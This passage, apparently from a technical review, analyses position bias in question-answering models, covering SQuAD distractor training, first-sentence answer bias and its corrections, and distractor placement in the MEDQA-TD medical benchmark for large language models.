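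Real SQuAD answers are spread less evenly. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) counts 28,263 of the 87,599 training answers, or 32%, in the first sentence. If the rest were spread evenly over the other four sentences of a five-sentence passage, each would hold about 17%. With random insertion, a first sentence that resembled the question would then be a distractor 38% of the time, and a last sentence 54% of the time. Random placement therefore leaves a weak positional cue, but appending creates a far stronger one.

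How much a model loses by following never-last also depends on the share of training passages that contain a distractor, which varies a great deal between the studies. Jia and Liang generated a distractor example for each training question and added these to the originals, so presumably about half of their training passages contained one. The table's third and fourth columns apply the five-sentence example, with evenly spread answers, to each study.

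| Study | Passages with a distractor | Chance that a last sentence resembling the question is a distractor | Training passages that never-last gets wrong | F1 on ordinary passages, without and with distractor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Bansal | 20% | 56% | 16% | 84.65, 83.76 |
| Jia and Liang | About 50% | 83% | 10% | 75.8, 75.1 |
| Marcus, one distractor | 100% | 100% | 0% | 83.9, lower |

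Wang and Bansal explain the retrained BiDAF's behaviour by saying that training never penalised it for ignoring the last sentence. That is true of Marcus's training set, where every passage ends in a distractor, but not of Jia and Liang's. About half of their passages were ordinary, and some of those must have had their answer in the last sentence.

The never-last rule would do even worse on Wang and Bansal's own mixture. A last sentence that resembles the question is a distractor only 56% of the time in that mixture, so rejecting all such sentences would be little better than tossing a coin. Yet their reader scored 27.6 points lower when the distractor moved to the front. When two sentences compete, position predicts the distractor perfectly, so the reader probably learned to compare their positions.

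### Ordinary passages rule out the literal version

On ordinary passages, retraining lowered the score of Wang and Bansal's reader by 0.9 points from 84.65, and that of Jia and Liang's by 0.7 points from 75.8. Since 17% of the answers are in the last sentence, the scores would have fallen to about 70 and about 63 if the models had learned only to never answer from that sentence.

The 17% is an estimate, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Wang and Bansal give three, five and seven sentences as typical passage lengths, and in a seven-sentence passage the same assumption puts 11% of answers in the last sentence. Their reader would still lose nearly 10 points by following never-last. Distractor training might have improved the reader elsewhere and hidden some of the loss, but it would have had to add about 9 points to a model that was already among the best of its time. So neither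 reader literally ignored the last sentence.

The retrained models may still have been somewhat worse at answering from the last sentence. If all of Wang and Bansal's 0.9-point overall loss fell on questions whose answer was in the last sentence, F1 on those questions would have dropped by about 5 points. Neither pair of researchers nor Marcus split the scores on ordinary passages by which sentence held the answer. Doing so would require no new training and would directly measure how far each model had learned to ignore last sentences.

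The sentence-selecting readers that Chen and colleagues tested could show the same thing more directly, because we can see which sentences they select. One could retrain such a reader on appended distractors and count how often it selects the last sentence of an ordinary passage. A reader that had learned never-last would almost never select it, while one that had learned end-loses would select it about as often as before retraining.

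Raising the share of distractor passages should in principle make never-last more attractive, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did vary that share, from 10% to 50%. Their small model, ELECTRA-small, has 14 million parameters. These are its exact-match scores:

| Distractor examples in training | AddSent | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99 | 78.16 |
| 10% | 64.78 | 63.54 |
| 20% | 66.57 | 62.85 |
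| 30% | 50.90 | 50.19 |
| 50% | 45.62 | 44.87 |

The losses of about 15 points on ordinary passages at 10% and 20% are close to the loss the never-last rule would cause. But a reader moving towards that rule should have kept a high AddSent score as the share rose. Above 20%, its score fell below the untrained reader's, and its loss on ordinary passages grew to 33 points, more than last-sentence answers could plausibly explain. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attribute this to the model's small capacity.

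The training and test examples may also overlap. The paper reports training on 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, which is exactly the size of the SQuAD development set. Overlap is only a guess based on that number, but it would help explain why the larger model gained 4.5 points on ordinary passages after the same kind of training. We can't tell from these scores which rule either model learned.

### Earlier than the evidence, or last in the passage

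Scores on ordinary passages can't show whether a model learned to prefer the earlier of two similar sentences or to ignore the final sentence, because neither rule affects those scores. Scores on passages with one distractor added at the start help a little. A reader that always preferred the earlier sentence would choose that distractor every time and score lower than a reader without distractor training, but Wang and Bansal's retrained reader scored higher, 51.96 against 41.46. They also trained a reader with distractors at the start and tested it with distractors at the end. A strict preference for the later sentence would have lowered its score, but it scored 60.22, against 42.45 for the reader without distractor training.

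This excludes a strict ordering rule, but a model could still prefer earlier sentences more mildly and have learned something else that compensated for it. AddSentRandom allows another comparison, because a distractor in the middle of a passage can come after the evidence without being last.

In the five-sentence example, a randomly inserted distractor lands at the very end 1 time in 6. If the reader resisted it only there, and did as badly everywhere else as at the front, the expected score would be

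1/6 × 79.55 + 5/6 × 51.96 = 56.6.

If what mattered was whether the distractor came after the evidence, it would resist half of the distractors, and the expected score would be

1/2 × 79.55 + 1/2 × 51.96 = 65.8.

The reader scored 59.03, which is closer to the prediction for the end-loses rule. It is reasonable to assume that a distractor in the middle does as much harm as one at the front, because the untrained reader's scores for random and front placement differed by only a point.

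However, Wang and Bansal report worst-case scores. If they drew a new random position for each candidate sentence, at least one sentence was likely to land somewhere harmful, so both predictions would fall towards 52 and the comparison would no longer favour end-loses. They do not say whether they did this.

### Adding a second distractor

Marcus's experiment separates the two rules more clearly because it varies the number of distractors. It is a small single-author study with one score per condition. Marcus wrote a few distractors by hand to guide GPT-3.5-Turbo. For the question "What are the Siouan-speaking tribes?", they include "The Iroquoian-speaking tribes are Cherokee" and "The Nahuatl-speaking tribes are Aztec".

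Each training set had 64,280 passages and each test set 8,992. The table compares the reader trained on one appended distractor per passage with the readers trained on four or five.

| Distractors per training passage | Ordinary passages | One appended | Two appended | One prepended | Two to five prepended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Below 83.9 | 84.2 | 34.4 | 24.1 | Below 26 |
| Four or five | Between 75 and 83.9 | Above 75 | Above 75 | Below 40 | Above 70 |

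The earlier-wins rule doesn't predict the first reader's drop from 84.2 to 34.4, because the evidence still comes before both distractors. The content rule doesn't predict it either, because the second distractor is wrong for the same kind of reason as the first.

The never-last and end-loses rules are both consistent with the score of 34.4 with two distractors. Each rules out the final distractor and leaves the other to compete with the evidence. That is roughly the task of an untrained model with one distractor, where ELECTRA-Small scored 29.3, not far from 34.4. Scores stayed below 35 with three, four and five appended distractors, as expected if only the last one is ruled out.

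Both rules can also explain why this reader did worse than the untrained one on every set with prepended distractors. With a distractor at the front, the evidence is sometimes in the last sentence, and either rule then removes the right answer. If the untrained reader scored about 29 with one distractor at the front, as it did with one at the end, losing the 17% of answers in the last sentence would lower its score to about 24. The retrained reader scored 24.1. The match may be a coincidence, because the 17% is an estimate and the 29 is an assumption. Marcus reports only that the untrained reader scored higher than the retrained one on that set.

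Scores on ordinary passages would distinguish between the two remaining rules. A reader that follows never-last should score about 70, and one that follows end-loses should score close to 83.9, the score of the reader without distractor training. Marcus reports only that all the readers with distractor training scored below 83.9 on ordinary passages. His reader was not penalized in training for following never-last, so it may well have learned that rule, even though Jia and Liang's and Wang and Bansal's readers did not.

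### Training on four or five distractors

A reader trained with four distractors after every passage could learn never to answer from the last four sentences and still make no errors in training. On an ordinary five-sentence passage, it could then answer only from the first sentence, which holds about a third of SQuAD answers, so its F1 would be below 30. Marcus's readers scored above 75, so they had not learned to discard a fixed block of sentences.

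Neither rule explains why the retrained models resisted two to five distractors at the front but failed with only one. The earlier-wins rule would explain the failure with one distractor, but it predicts the same failure with two or more. The content rule explains the success with two or more but not the failure with one, which should be the easier case.

The readers may have learned to reject sentences that resemble each other, which would explain all of these scores. Distractors written for the same question tend to share a pattern, as the two sentences about tribes do, while the evidence sentence is usually phrased differently. In training with four or five distractors, each distractor had several near copies in the passage and the evidence sentence had none. A reader could therefore reject any sentence that had a near copy, and this would work at the front of the passage as well as at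 the end.

When a passage has only one distractor, there is no near copy of it in the passage, so the model would have to identify it some other way. The model scored above 75 with the single distractor at the end and below 40 with it at the front, so it evidently relied partly on position. If this account is right, including more distractors per passage taught the model to spot near copies but did not stop it from using position.

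Nobody has tested this explanation, but a simple test would be to put one distractor at each end of the passage. If the model rejects near copies wherever they are, it should reject both. If it rejects only adjacent runs of similar sentences, or relies on position, the distractor at the start should still mislead it. Another test could put two distractors with quite different wording at the start. A model that depends on similarity between the distractors should then do badly, even though it does well with two that are similarly worded.

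### A penalty on the last sentence

Never-last and end-loses may be less distinct than the table of rules suggests. BiDAF and many similar readers divide a fixed total of probability among possible answers, so a higher probability for an answer in the distractor leaves less for one in the evidence. Retraining could have lowered the score of any answer in the last sentence without ruling it out. The size of that penalty would then determine which of the two rules the model appeared to follow.

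In a made-up example, the evidence sentence scores 6 for its match with the question, a distractor scores 7 and the best of the other sentences scores 2. Without retraining, the model always picks the distractor. Now suppose that retraining subtracts 3 from the score of whichever sentence comes last.

| Passage | Evidence | Best competitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answer in last sentence | 6 − 3 = 3 | 2 | Right |
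| One appended distractor | 6 | 7 − 3 = 4 | Right |
| Two appended distractors | 6 | 7 | Wrong |
| One prepended, evidence not last | 6 | 7 | Wrong |
| One prepended, evidence last | 6 − 3 = 3 | 7 | Wrong |

These are the predictions of end-loses, and the reader can produce them without counting how many sentences resemble the question. An answer in the last sentence of an ordinary passage still wins after the penalty because no other sentence scores high enough to beat it. With a penalty of 5, the evidence in the first row would score 1 and lose to an unrelated sentence, which is how never-last behaves.

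The penalty can also make a reader worse than it was before retraining. Suppose the evidence comes last and scores 6, while a weaker distractor at the front scores 5. The original reader correctly chooses the evidence, but the retrained reader lowers the evidence's score to 3 and chooses the distractor.

A reader should learn a smaller penalty on the last sentence when more of the ordinary passages in its training data have their answer there, because a large penalty would make it get those passages wrong. That would fit the difference between Wang and Bansal's reader and Marcus's on prepended distractors, and the larger loss on ordinary passages that Liu and colleagues found.

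The models and distractors in these comparisons differ, as well as the mixtures. To test the penalty account, an experimenter could train one model on several mixtures, keep the appended distractors the same, and measure F1 on ordinary passages whose answer is in the last sentence. If the account is right, this score should fall as the share of distractor passages rises towards 100%, while F1 on other ordinary passages should change little.

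### What the content rule would have to mean

Wang and Bansal's model trained with randomly placed distractors did well wherever the distractor appeared, which a penalty for the last sentence can't explain. The model may have learned the content rule, or it may only have learned to spot a sentence that didn't belong in the passage.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that spotting such sentences can be enough. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences, unrelated to the task, at random places in each training passage and trained their readers to avoid selecting them. They tested the readers on FEVER, a dataset in which a model judges whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. Before this training, inserting a sentence modelled on the claim lowered one reader's accuracy from 87.8% to 82.6%. Afterwards, the same attack lowered it only from 87.6% to 87.0%.

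When the attack sentence came first, this reader selected the evidence and left out the attack sentence in 65.4% of cases, up from 31.8%. The random sentences could hardly have taught it to compare names and dates with the claim, because they did not resemble the claim. It seems more likely that the reader became better at recognising text from elsewhere, a useful skill that doesn't require working out whether a sentence answers the question.

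AddSent's distractors may often let a reader do the same. In a sample of 100 failures by the BiDAF ensemble, Jia and Liang found that 75 distractors had a changed name, 33 had an antonym and 17 had a changed number or date, with some having more than one kind of change. A changed name often introduces someone whom the passage never mentions. A reader could reject the sentence about Tadakatsu simply because the rest of the passage is about Tesla, without noticing that the question is about Tesla too.

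A stricter test would use distractors that fit the passage. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" keeps the question's subject and changes only the year, so it is harder to reject for seeming out of place, but a model can still reject it by comparing the year with the question. The same sentence would be the right evidence if the question asked where Tesla moved in 1881. An experimenter could ask both questions about the same passage, with that sentence in each position. A model that follows the content rule should change its answer from "Prague" to "Chicago" when the year in the question changes. A model that rejects the added sentence because of its position or because it seems out of place will get the second question wrong.

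## Training sets whose answers all lie in one sentence

The ordinary passages in Jia and Liang's and Wang and Bansal's training sets discouraged models from ignoring the last sentence altogether. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko and colleagues trained models only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence, without any distractors, so no training passage contradicted a rule based on position. They then tested the models on the ordinary development set, where 3,637 of the 10,570 answers are in the first sentence.

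After training only on examples with answers in the first sentence, BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 85.81 F1 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it came later. Its overall score was 37.48, compared with 85.06 when it was trained on a random sample of the same size. BiDAF scored 72.91 on first-sentence answers and 4.34 on later ones, while XLNet, another pretrained model, scored 87.24 and 16.77.

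BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to only 0.66% of the questions whose answers were after the first sentence, so it very nearly followed the rule of answering only from the first sentence. Reading-comprehension models can evidently learn such a rule when the training set has no exceptions to it.

*Single-Sentence Reader* (Tran and Kretchmar, 2023) repeated the experiment with the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT. On average, the six models scored 91.1 on first-sentence answers and 22.9 on later ones. When trained on the same number of unselected questions, they scored 90.3 and 89.8. The large versions did no better on later answers than the base versions. RoBERTa scored 34.3 in its base version and 22.2 in its large one, SpanBERT scored 26.0 and 20.2, and both versions of BERT scored 17.5.

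### What the later sentences teach

Ko and colleagues also trained on two altered versions of the first-sentence set. In one they cut each passage off after its first sentence, and in the other they shuffled the sentences. They left the test passages unchanged. The table gives overall F1.

| Training set | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the same size | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
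| Answers in the first sentence only | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same, cut after the first sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| The same, sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

The cut passages contained only the first sentence, which held every answer. After training on them, BERT still scored 81.18 on full passages, so a lack of practice with later sentences can't explain the score of 37.48. The low score seems to come from training on later sentences that never contain the answer. This training lowers the probability the model assigns to answers in those sentences, which it can do by learning to avoid their positions. A one-sentence passage has no later positions to avoid. Ko and colleagues attribute the effect to where the answers fall relative to the length of the input, which is compatible with this explanation.

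Shuffling, like placing distractors at random, works because position no longer predicts the answer. Ko and colleagues don't recommend either alteration as a remedy. A finer bias, such as one towards particular word positions, could remain, and a model trained on cut or scrambled passages can't learn to combine sentences.

Tran and Kretchmar nevertheless built a remedy on the one-sentence idea by training a reader model on first sentences alone. At test time, another model rewrites each sentence of the passage so that it makes sense by itself. The reader answers from each rewritten sentence separately, and the system keeps the answer with the highest confidence. This worked poorly until they added training questions that were unanswerable from the given sentence, which lowered the reader's confidence on irrelevant sentences. The average score on later answers then rose from 50.8 to 73.4.

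That is a large improvement on 22.9, but cutting the training passages may work better. For BERT-base, Tran and Kretchmar's scores average 71.3 over the whole development set, about 10 points below the 81.18 that Ko and colleagues obtained by training on cut passages and testing on whole ones. The two teams' training settings differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model that sees the whole passage can compare the sentences directly and doesn't depend on a second model to replace pronouns correctly.

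### Measurements inside BERT

To see how the bias arises inside BERT, Ko and colleagues compared each word's initial vector with its vectors in later layers. They measured how much information about the word remained using cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. In the last layer of the model trained on first-sentence answers, similarity was high for the first few words of the passage and then dropped. The model trained on all of SQuAD did not show this pattern.

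They also ranked the words of each passage by this similarity and by the model's score for each word as a possible answer. They found that the two rankings agreed much more closely in the biased model, especially in the last few layers, and concluded that its predictions rely heavily on the first few words.

These are correlations, and one experiment by Ko and colleagues suggests that the uneven similarity is more a symptom than a cause. They added a term to the training objective to make BERT keep the same amount of word information at every position. If the unevenness caused the bias, this should have helped much more than it did, but the score on later answers rose only from 12.12 to 15.72. They report only one strength for the term, and a stronger one might do more. Changing the position numbers that BERT receives had a larger effect. They drew 384 numbers at random from the 512 available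 and assigned them to the words in ascending order, so the words kept their order but not their exact positions. This raised the score on later answers to 34.63 but lowered the score on first-sentence answers by 5 points.

### Answers in other sentences

The same failure appears when all the training answers are in some other sentence, though its size varies.

| Place of all training answers | Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
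|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 28,263 | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| Second | 20,593 | 25.74 | 43.14 | 55.01 |
| Third | 15,567 | 19.04 | 52.89 | 54.56 |
| Fourth | 10,379 | 16.50 | 58.01 | 58.74 |
| Fifth or later | 12,610 | 19.65 | 66.69 | 66.67 |

BERT does better as the answers in its training set move to later sentences, even though most of those sets are smaller. Ko and colleagues explain that the first sentence always starts at the first word, while the fourth may start almost anywhere, so its position is harder to learn. The positions of Wang and Bansal's distractors were likewise harder to learn in the middle of the passage than at either end. BiDAF doesn't follow the pattern, perhaps because it is not pretrained and is more affected by small training sets.

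Ko and colleagues counted sentences only from the start of the passage, so none of these sets has all its answers in the last sentence. Such a set would be the opposite of training data with appended distractors, where the added last sentence never contains the answer.

The effect also appears outside Wikipedia paragraphs. On NewsQA, which uses CNN articles, BERT scored 27.99 after training on first-sentence answers, 56.15 after training on later answers and 69.94 after training on everything. On NaturalQuestions, which uses Google searches, the scores were 56.79, 49.59 and 78.79 in the same order, so leaving out first-sentence answers lowered the score more than leaving out later ones. Some of these losses occurred because the restricted training sets are smaller than the full ones.

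### Subtracting the position model

Ko and colleagues' main remedy keeps the biased training set and changes how the reader learns from it. It has three steps:

1. Count how often the training answers fall in each sentence. These counts form a position model, which never looks at the question or the text.
2. During training, combine the position model's prediction with the reader's, and adjust the reader so that the combined prediction is right.
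3. At test time, remove the position model and use the reader alone.

If the position model already predicts that answers come first, the combined prediction improves little when the reader learns this too, so the reader has to improve it in some other way.

Let p_i be the probability that the reader gives to word i as the start of the answer, and b_i the weight that the position model gives it. The simple product is

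p̂_i = softmax(log p_i + log b_i).

Softmax turns the sums back into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so p̂_i is proportional to p_i × b_i. A second calculation handles the end of the answer in the same way. The version with learned weighting is

p̂_i = softmax(log p_i + g(X) log b_i),

where X is the reader's internal representation of the example and g(X) is a positive number that the reader learns to calculate from it. A large g(X) gives the position model more influence.

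The learned weighting is much more effective. The table shows F1 after training on first-sentence answers.

| Reader and correction | First-sentence answers | Later answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| BERT, simple product | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| BERT, learned weighting | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |
| BiDAF, none | 72.91 | 4.34 | 27.92 |
| BiDAF, simple product | 73.87 | 4.48 | 28.36 |
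| BiDAF, learned weighting | 66.79 | 60.77 | 62.84 |
| XLNet, none | 87.24 | 16.77 | 45.27 |
| XLNet, simple product | 87.88 | 39.93 | 56.43 |
| XLNet, learned weighting | 82.05 | 77.65 | 79.16 |

### Why the simple product does so little

The published formulas suggest an explanation, although Ko and colleagues don't give it. The formulas set log b_i, not b_i, equal to the share of training answers in the sentence. When every answer is in the first sentence, log b_i is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The simple product therefore multiplies the probability of each word in the first sentence by e, or about 2.7, which is a weak correction for a sentence that always holds the answer. Learned weighting multiplies log b_i by g(X), which averaged 7.42 in BERT's training, and at that value the factor is e^7.42, or about 1,670.

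Suppose a passage has five sentences and the model initially gives each one 20% of the probability. If every training answer is in the first sentence, training pushes that sentence's total probability towards 100%.

| Correction | Factor for the first sentence | Combined probability of the first sentence | Probability the reader itself must give it for a combined 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | 99% |
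| Simple product | 2.7 | 40% | 97% |
| Learned weighting | 1,670 | 99.8% | 6% |

With the simple product, the reader still has to learn to put nearly all its probability on the first sentence. The learned weight lets the position model supply almost all of that preference, so the reader doesn't have to favor any sentence.

An ordinary logarithm would have made the simple product even stronger. The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the combined prediction would rule out later sentences entirely and the reader would never learn to avoid them. This would be much like cutting the passage after its first sentence. BERT scores similarly with the learned weight (81.64) and with cut passages (81.18).

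A version that counts answers by word position instead of by sentence hardly helped. BERT scored 38.41 with the simple product and 38.59 with the learned weighting. The same interpretation would explain this result. If answers were spread over about 30 word positions, the average log b_i would be only 0.03, and even a weight of 7.42 would multiply a word's probability by only about 1.3.

This explanation is an inference from the formulas and the average weight, and the code that Ko and colleagues ran may differ from the formulas in detail. Running the simple product with a fixed weight of 7.42 would test the explanation. If it is right, BERT should score close to 80 without any learned weighting.

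The correction would probably help less with a reading model trained on appended distractors. In the earlier example of 1,000 training passages, 10% of the answers are still in the last sentence. A position model that counted from the end could represent this mild shortage, but not a rule that applies only when two sentences resemble the question, because it takes neither the question nor the text as input.

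### The natural skew in SQuAD

Ordinary SQuAD is also skewed toward early sentences. Ko and colleagues found 32% of training answers in the first sentence, 24% in the second, 18% in the third, 12% in the fourth and 14% in later sentences. The shares fall partly because short passages have no fourth or fifth sentence.

This milder skew did not visibly hurt BERT's performance. After training on all of SQuAD, it scored 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on later ones, and neither version of the correction changed the overall score by more than a quarter of a point. The collapse to 12.12 therefore shows what a model can learn from an extreme training set, but it doesn't show that every SQuAD model looks mainly at the first sentence. Consistent with this, Wang and Bansal's model trained without distractors did almost equally badly with distractors at the front and at the end.

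Equal averages don't prove that position has no influence, because the two groups contain different questions. If questions about first sentences were harder, a preference for first sentences could offset the difficulty and leave the averages equal. Moving the same evidence sentence to different places while keeping the question the same would show whether position matters.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, built training sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share of answers that came after the passage's first sentence. BERT-base scored equally well on first-sentence and later answers when that share was 70%, close to the 68% in SQuAD itself. Above 70%, its scores on first-sentence answers fell.

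They also tested whether models learn to use position more readily than other shortcuts that work equally well. For every training question, the answer was in the first sentence, that sentence shared the longest run of words with the question, and the answer was the only phrase of the right type, such as the only date. They then tested the models on questions where just one of these clues worked. BERT and RoBERTa scored highest when the clue was position, and much of that gain came in the first few hundred training steps. Both models also did better with either of the other clues than with none, so they had learned a mixture of all three.

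A second measurement gives a similar ranking. Shinoda and colleagues estimated how many bits it would take to send the correct answers to someone who had the passages and questions and used a model that learned from the answers already sent. The easier a clue is to learn, the fewer bits are needed. For BERT on NaturalQuestions, the answers took 6.28 kilobits when position was the only clue that worked, 12.24 when it was word matching and 11.76 when it was answer type. On SQuAD the differences were much smaller, and word matching was easier than position for RoBERTa to learn.

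If position is usually the easier clue, a model trained on appended distractors may well learn to use it before learning to compare names and dates. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) supports the general point. It reports that models learn questions with a shortcut earlier than harder ones, and that a high share of shortcut questions hinders later learning.

### Position relative to the question's words

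An answer also has a position relative to the words that the passage shares with the question. In *Look to the Right* (2022), Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa define this relative position, d, as the distance from the answer to the nearest shared word, negative if that word comes before the answer. For "How often is Notre Dame's the Juggler published?", the relevant words in the passage are "is released twice a year". The nearest shared word, "is", comes two words before "twice", so d is −2. If the answer itself contains a shared word, d is 0.

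BERT-base was trained on subsets of SQuAD selected by d, each with 21,266 to 33,256 questions. The table shows F1 for three of the subsets and for all of SQuAD.

| Training answers | Tested at d = −1 | Tested at d = 0 | Tested at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.25 | 86.47 | 92.49 |
| After the shared word (d ≤ −1) | 88.38 | 67.82 | 71.62 |
| Containing a shared word (d = 0) | 73.11 | 82.85 | 67.72 |
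| Before the shared word (d ≥ 1) | 74.08 | 63.21 | 90.28 |

Each reader does best on the kind of answer it trained on. Smaller training sets can't explain losses of 15 to 25 points, since BERT lost less than 4 when Ko and colleagues cut SQuAD to a random sample of similar size. But these readers fail far less completely than those trained on first-sentence answers, so a bias in relative position does much less damage to the ability to find answers.

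This is a different kind of position from the one AddSent holds constant. A model could have no preference for first or last sentences and still choose words that come just after a word shared with the question. AddSent's distractors contain many such shared words, and shuffling the sentences would not remove that tendency.

Shinoda and colleagues applied the same two corrections with two new position models. One of them, PosOnly, takes as input which passage words also occur in the question, but not the words themselves, so researchers don't have to describe the skew in advance. For the reader trained on answers after the shared word, PosOnly with learned weighting raised the score at d = 1 from 71.62 to 82.66 and lowered it at d = −1 from 88.38 to 86.25.

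Their other position model assigns probabilities by a fixed rule, and the published formula appears to have left and right reversed. When the training answers come after a shared word, it assigns probability to the words before one. Those words are usually wrong, so a reader would have to learn to avoid them, and would still avoid them after the position model was removed. The scores fit this explanation. With the simple product, the reader trained at d ≤ −1 fell from 71.62 to 25.23 at d = 1, and the one trained at d ≥ 1 fell from 74.08 to 29.08 at d = −1. The reversal makes no difference in a fourth training set, where the shared word is directly next to the answer on either side. There the fixed rule with learned weighting raised the scores at all other distances by 4 to 8 points. The advantage that Shinoda and colleagues report for PosOnly may therefore come partly from a mistake in the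 fixed rule.

The strength of the correction is hard to set even when the position model is correct. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) applied learned weighting to several SQuAD biases and found that the result depended heavily on the scale of the bias model's probabilities. A nearly certain bias model pushes the reading model to avoid right answers altogether, so they had to limit the bias model's confidence. On three other datasets, the method lowered F1 by 5.3 points on average. Their simplest alternative was to repeat examples of the rarer kind until both kinds were equally common, and it was the only method that reduced every bias they addressed. Their scores on other datasets cover six biases, which do not include the position of the sentence containing the answer.

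### Skewed positions in language models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later studied the same learning in transformers, the architecture behind language models. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, they trained small networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by a label. A final item matched one of the eight, and the network had to return that item's label. Because the items were vectors rather than words, they could control exactly where the correct answer appeared.

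When the matching item was always first, always in the middle or always last in the training data, networks that received position information learned to favour that position. Other networks received no position information but had a causal mask, which lets each item use only earlier ones, as in most large language models. These networks could learn to favour the beginning but not the end. Even when the training answers were spread evenly across positions, networks with a causal mask favoured earlier items, and this bias was stronger in networks with more layers.

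Wu and colleagues also looked for "lost in the middle", a pattern in which a model uses information at both ends of its input better than information between them. They found it only when the training answers were at both ends. However, in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) derive a similar U-shaped pattern from the architecture alone. Their theory includes residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, while Wu and colleagues' theory leaves them out. Both the data and the architecture are therefore possible sources of the skew in a full language model.

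In multiple-choice questions, position bias concerns where the correct option appears. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B's results varied a great deal when the correct option moved, and that larger models' results varied much less. Adding five worked examples to the prompt improved most models overall but worsened the position bias in three of them, including the large DeepSeek-V3.2. A skew in the examples could have that effect. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the bias in almost all cases.

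*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) finds that language models put the correct option in some positions more often than others, including when they write questions about a reading passage, and that this bias is often stronger in larger models. A model trained on such questions could learn to guess the answer from an option's position, but shuffling the options before training would prevent this without changing the passage.

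Reward models, which score the answers of other models during training, also have position biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them with the correct answer at different places in a list of options. One model, based on DeBERTa, strongly favoured the last option, and all the others favoured the first over the last. The paper reduced the bias in many cases by finding and removing a direction in the model's internal representations that separates "correct answer first" from "correct answer last". Unlike Ko and colleagues' correction, this method works on a model that has already been trained and doesn't require knowing how its training answers were distributed.

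## Moving distractors in passages read by large language models

The models described so far became sensitive to position because the answers or distractors in their training data were always in the same place. Current large language models learn from a far wider range of text, and the ones discussed here are not known to have been retrained on passages that end in a distractor. On the medical questions mentioned in the first section, a distractor does the most harm as the final sentence, whereas it would do the least harm there if the models ignored that sentence.

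### How MEDQA-TD chooses its distractors

*EXCISE* introduces the set, MEDQA-TD, which builds on MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each item has a passage of about seven sentences describing a patient, followed by a question about the case and four options. Unlike in SQuAD, the answer is not a span of the passage, so a model needs medical knowledge as well as the case. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give 25%.

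The researchers added a distractor to each of 1,273 test questions, a single sentence that suggests a wrong option but has no bearing on the patient. In one case the right answer is "smudge cells", a finding in a blood sample, and the distractor is "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers." With this sentence added, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, chose "teardrop cells". Each question has two versions, one with a *bystander* distractor, which gives a medical detail about someone other than the patient, and one with a *nonliteral* distractor, which uses a medical term in a joke or metaphor.

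GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, wrote eight candidate sentences for each wrong option. It then named the options that each candidate brought to mind, once with the options in their usual order and once in reverse. A candidate survived only if it pointed to the intended wrong option, or to several wrong options, and never to the correct one. Finally, the same model answered the question with each surviving candidate in the text, and the researchers kept the candidate with the largest value of

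log P(wrong option) − log P(correct option),

where the wrong option is whichever one the model rates highest. If the model gives a wrong option 60% and the correct one 20%, the value is log 3, or about 1.1. If it gives both 40%, the value is 0.

For each question and distractor type, MEDQA-TD uses the same sentence with every model and at every position. This avoids the repeated worst-case search that weakened Wang and Bansal's comparison.

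Two doctoral students from a medical school's geriatric epidemiology laboratory, who had not helped build the set, checked a random sample of 100 questions. Neither thought any distractor changed the correct answer. When asked whether a clinician would use the distractor as evidence, one student answered "possibly" for one question and the other for four, and neither ever answered "yes". The check was small, but it supports the claim that the distractors leave the answers unchanged. It apparently covered only the original version, with the distractor at the end.

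### Nine models at three positions

In the original version, the distractor comes between the case description and the question. The researchers also moved it, unchanged, to the middle of the description and to the front. The table gives the accuracy of nine models, averaged here over the two types of distractor.

| Model | No distractor | End | Middle | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.7 | 40.7 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
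| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 33.7 | 42.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.0 | 36.2 | 44.6 | 44.7 |
| Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct | 51.5 | 29.1 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 58.4 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.2 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 70.9 | 50.7 | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.3 | 51.9 | 59.0 | 57.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 74.6 | 55.1 | 61.9 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 77.5 | 57.0 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| Average | 65.7 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 50.5 |

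Every row has its lowest value when the distractor is at the end of the passage. This also holds for each type of distractor separately, with gaps of 4.1 to 10.5 points. The nine rows cover eight models because Qwen3-8B appears both with and without written reasoning. A ninth model, the medical Llama-3-Meerkat-8B, follows the same pattern with gaps of 9.5 to 12.6 points.

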